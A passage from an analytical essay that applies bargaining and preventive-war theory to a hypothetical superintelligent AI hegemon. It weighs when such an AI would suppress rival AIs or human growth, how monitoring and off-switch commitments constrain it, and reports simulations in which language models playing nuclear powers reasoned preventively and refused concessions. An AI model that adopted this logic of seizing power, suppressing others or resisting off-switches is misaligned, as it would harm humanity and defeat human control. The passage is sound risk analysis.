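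A superintelligent hegemon might also lose less than earlier hegemons by holding others back. The United States gained markets and allies from the recovery of Japan and West Germany, but an AI that could make and invent nearly everything better than people might gain little from human growth. This would strengthen the case for suppression, unless the AI valued human prosperity for its own sake.

Even force that takes little effort could escalate. States often limit their wars by observing an obvious boundary, such as a river, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so he sees few such boundaries in a war with one. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight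 without limits. If only one keeps to the limits, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side will then hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

### How fast a challenger could catch up

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to shift power quickly. Developers can make systems more capable by adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help design better AI. He also cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argued that rational states may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. Sudden jumps are more dangerous because the weaker side cannot make a concession in return for each small gain as it comes.

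A second AI could therefore give the hegemon much less time than a rising state gives its rivals. A challenger that started with about 1 per cent of the hegemon's strength and grew four percentage points a year faster would need about 110 years to reach parity, again set at 80 per cent of the hegemon's strength. If its relative strength doubled every month instead, it would need a little over six months. The hegemon might then have to act on its first suspicion, without the time it would have with the slower challenger to try every alternative to force.

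The speed of AI strengthens the case for suppressing rival AI projects but probably weakens the case for suppressing ordinary human growth. A hegemon that thinks much faster than people would have a long time, by its own standards, to respond to anything they did without AI.

Goldstein's remedies include a cap on increases in AI capabilities and limits on AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. He meant humans to impose these on AI, but a hegemon could impose them on its challengers. That would be suppression, since it would deliberately stop a rival's growth, but it would be much narrower than holding back whole economies.

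### What the hegemon can see

If Debs and Monteiro are right that states attack mainly when they can't observe each other's military investment, a hegemon that could watch every large data centre should have less reason to suppress challengers on suspicion. It could track electricity use and chip shipments more thoroughly than any intelligence agency has.

The monitoring would have to be extremely good, however. Suppose the patient hegemon suspects a secret programme that would cut its odds from 99 to 98 per cent. Under the hard terms, it attacks if the probability m that the programme exists satisfies

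$$96.04m+97.03(1-m)<97, \quad\text{or}\quad m>\frac{0.03}{0.99}\approx 3\%$$

If the programme would cut its odds to 50 per cent, a probability of about one in 1,600 would be enough. More generous terms after the shift would raise both thresholds, but a patient hegemon would still want to be very sure that nobody was building a rival.

A superintelligent hegemon would be looking for projects that other capable AIs might be helping to hide. If it found one, it would still have to judge what the new system could do. Goldstein notes that test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and that AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. The hegemon might understand people very well but another superintelligence poorly. It might also need to watch people so closely that they would hardly consider it a limited guardian, even if it never used force against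 them.

### Promises a superintelligence could enforce

A post titled *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. For example, a challenger might let the hegemon examine its code and training, or accept changes that left it unable to attack. If such commitments worked, they would remove the main reason Fearon and Powell gave for preventive war.

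The hegemon could also enforce promises itself, but only while it was much stronger than the challenger. If a challenger promises to behave peacefully once it reaches parity and then breaks its word, the hegemon can punish it only by fighting an even war. A promise to stay below a certain size is easier to enforce, because the hegemon can act against a breach while it is still far ahead. With a superintelligent hegemon, challengers could therefore secure peace more easily by limiting their power, as Chadefaux proposed for states, than by promising to use great power kindly.

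Even a limit on size could be hard to negotiate. Goldstein argues that any deal that lets an AI improve itself a little also lets power shift a little. Off-switches cause a similar difficulty, because an AI that agrees to have one becomes weaker than it was when it negotiated.

Challengers would also want promises from the hegemon, and would have less reason to arm in secret if they trusted it to leave them alone. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, sketches a future in which the holder of a decisive advantage gives it up and shares power with everyone. In another, superintelligent systems enforce a treaty that stops any nation from taking over a large part of the others, and the parties can verify that those systems comply. But the essay's general forecast is that anyone who gained such an advantage would use it to entrench their influence. The example of the patient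 hegemon gives this forecast some support.

None of this is possible yet, because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably keep to its limits, as Patell and Guest found in their study of credible restraint. Until someone does, a hegemon has little reason to trust a rival AI's promises more than a state's.

### Growth that leaves the odds unchanged

Whether people could grow richer without alarming a patient hegemon depends on how strength turns into victory. Let H be the hegemon's strength and R the challenger's. A common way to model the hegemon's chance of winning is

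$$p=\frac{H^m}{H^m+R^m}$$

Here m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. A hegemon with strength 99 facing a challenger with strength 1 wins 99 per cent of the time, and if the challenger doubles in strength, this falls to 98 per cent. Under the hard terms, the patient hegemon would attack once the challenger had grown by about 3 per cent. If m is 3, the hegemon wins almost every time, and the challenger could grow nearly sixfold before the hegemon attacked. So a hegemon with the same lead in strength can tolerate much more growth if that lead is more decisive.

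The odds also stay the same if both sides grow at the same rate. But the hegemon might not want to keep growing. To become more capable, it might have to build a successor or alter itself substantially, and it could face the problem human developers face now of making sure the new system shares its aims. If it could not solve that problem, it might stay as it was and try to stop everyone else from catching up.

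People could have better houses, longer lives and more leisure without becoming much better able to overthrow the hegemon. Computing power is different because the same chips that serve a hospital can also help train a rival AI. The hegemon could let people have plenty of computing power if it could check every large training run and stop the dangerous ones. Otherwise it would probably want to cap computing power, and it would have to lower the cap as researchers learned to do more with the same number of chips.

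### A government over its subjects

A singleton with a monopoly on force would in some ways be more like a government than like one state among others. Governments mostly let their citizens get rich, but forbid private armies. A billionaire can hire lawyers and lobbyists, but not an army that could defeat the state's. This suggests that a secure hegemon could prohibit a few dangerous capabilities and leave most other growth alone.

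Some rulers have blocked industrialization even though it would have given them more to tax. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that new technology can make a ruler easier to remove, by enriching rival groups or causing unrest in unfamiliar places, so a ruler who fears being replaced may prefer a poorer country.

In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. They are more likely to do so if the ruler has blocked growth, but replacing a ruler is also disruptive. The ruler's advantage over a possible replacement is μ if the technology comes in and γμ if it does not, so a higher γ means that the technology does more to weaken the ruler's position. The ruler allows it if

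$$\alpha\,P\!\left[\tfrac12+\mu\right]\ \ge\ P\!\left[\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)\right]$$

P turns each bracket into a probability by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage μ | Chance of keeping power if the ruler allows the technology | Chance if the ruler blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
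|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

A ruler with no advantage allows growth because blocking it would make the citizens even more likely to choose someone else. A fully secure ruler allows it because it can't lead to their replacement. With these numbers, rulers block growth when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41, where they have a strong position but could still lose it.

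Acemoglu and Robinson used this result to explain why industrialization was so uneven in nineteenth-century Europe. They argued that the landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany were secure enough to accept industrialization, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it because they feared losing power. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary's rulers came to regard railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Between 1800 and 1913, industrial output per head rose about elevenfold in Germany but less than fivefold in Austria-Hungary and about threefold in Russia. These figures fit the theory but do not prove it, because the countries differed in many other ways. Russia's rulers did have reason to be afraid, since industrialization was followed by unrest in the cities and the revolution of 1905.

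The model suggests that a hegemon does not always become more tolerant as it gets stronger. A completely secure hegemon could safely tolerate growth, but a strong one that was still vulnerable to a new technology might block progress across a wide area. Likewise, in the bargaining example, the patient hegemon tolerated growth when its chance of winning stayed constant but attacked when that chance was about to fall by one percentage point.

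Acemoglu and Robinson also found that rulers are more likely to block change when they gain more from staying in power, and often less likely to do so when a foreign enemy threatens them. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War helped convince its rulers that they had to industrialize. A singleton would have no foreign enemy to fall behind, so it would lack one of the main reasons that have led fearful governments to accept growth.

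Governments have also needed their subjects to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. An AI with an automated workforce might not need humans for any of this. Human governments' tolerance of rich citizens is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would tolerate rich humans. A hegemonic state that its citizens still controlled would have stronger reasons to tolerate them.

### Politics inside the hegemon

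Elections can restrain a state from preventive war, but a faction's wish to stay in power can push it into one. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, points out that a misaligned AI would have no succession politics and no domestic audience to answer to. It would also have no cities or population that an enemy could threaten. Without domestic politics, an AI hegemon might lack both the usual restraints on preventive war and some of the usual motives for it, so it could be more or less likely to suppress challengers. Having no cities or population to threaten makes suppression more likely, because challengers would find the AI harder to deter.

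Without human politics, a superintelligent hegemon might also lack the desire for standing, which Lebow counted as the most common motive for war since 1648. But an AI that learned from human writing could have acquired a concern for reputation from it.

A state that relied on superintelligent AI would keep its ordinary politics but would also have to control the AI, a problem Gunitsky compares to a government's efforts to control its own army. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide their forces and keep units from sharing information, which makes their armies fight worse. A government that feared its AI might likewise keep it weaker or more fragmented than it could be. This would presumably leave the government less secure against outside challengers and so more inclined to suppress them.

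### Misperception and simulated crises

A superintelligent hegemon might estimate its chances of winning a war far better than human generals have, but a peaceful deal also requires the other side to agree with the estimate. Suppose, in Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, that war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake. If one side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, they expect to get 48 and 56 per cent of the stake by fighting. These shares add up to 104 per cent, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

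When war would destroy less, smaller disagreements about who would win can cause it. Suppose war would destroy only 1 per cent of the stake, and the hegemon correctly thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning. If the challenger thinks its own chance is 3 per cent instead of 1, what the two sides expect to get from war again adds up to more than the whole stake. A hegemon could therefore end up at war because of the challenger's mistake. Goldstein expects humans in particular to be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI could ever be a serious opponent.

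*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) provides some early evidence on how AI systems reason about decline. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. One state had more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

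Two of the seven scenarios had a rising challenger and a declining hegemon, and Payne reports that preventive reasoning appeared in every game that used either scenario. In one of those games, Claude played the hegemon and wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Much of this reasoning came from the design of the games. The declining hegemon's scenario included the line "Appearing weak will accelerate your decline" and a warning that backing down would bring challenges around the world. Claude, playing a rising power, cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". The power-transition prompts that Payne prints don't include that phrase, so it presumably came from another part of the instructions. Payne also made the same state the aggressor in every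 game, and in the game where Claude remarked on limited time, that state was the declining hegemon. Territory generally went to whichever side escalated further, so conceding was a poor way to win.

The simulations therefore show that language models can follow preventive logic when someone tells them they are in decline. The simulations are much weaker evidence that a model would judge for itself that it was declining, or that it would attack if it reached that judgment. Only nine games had no fixed deadline, and the power-transition games were a subset of those. None of the models was superintelligent, and Payne expected newer ones to replace them soon.

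The results on prediction and deadlines may matter more for a hegemon. Payne found that GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponents would escalate, while Gemini tended to overestimate. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But if being told that time is running out can change an AI's behaviour that much, a challenger's enemies might provoke the hegemon into suppressing it by convincing the hegemon that its advantage was about to disappear.
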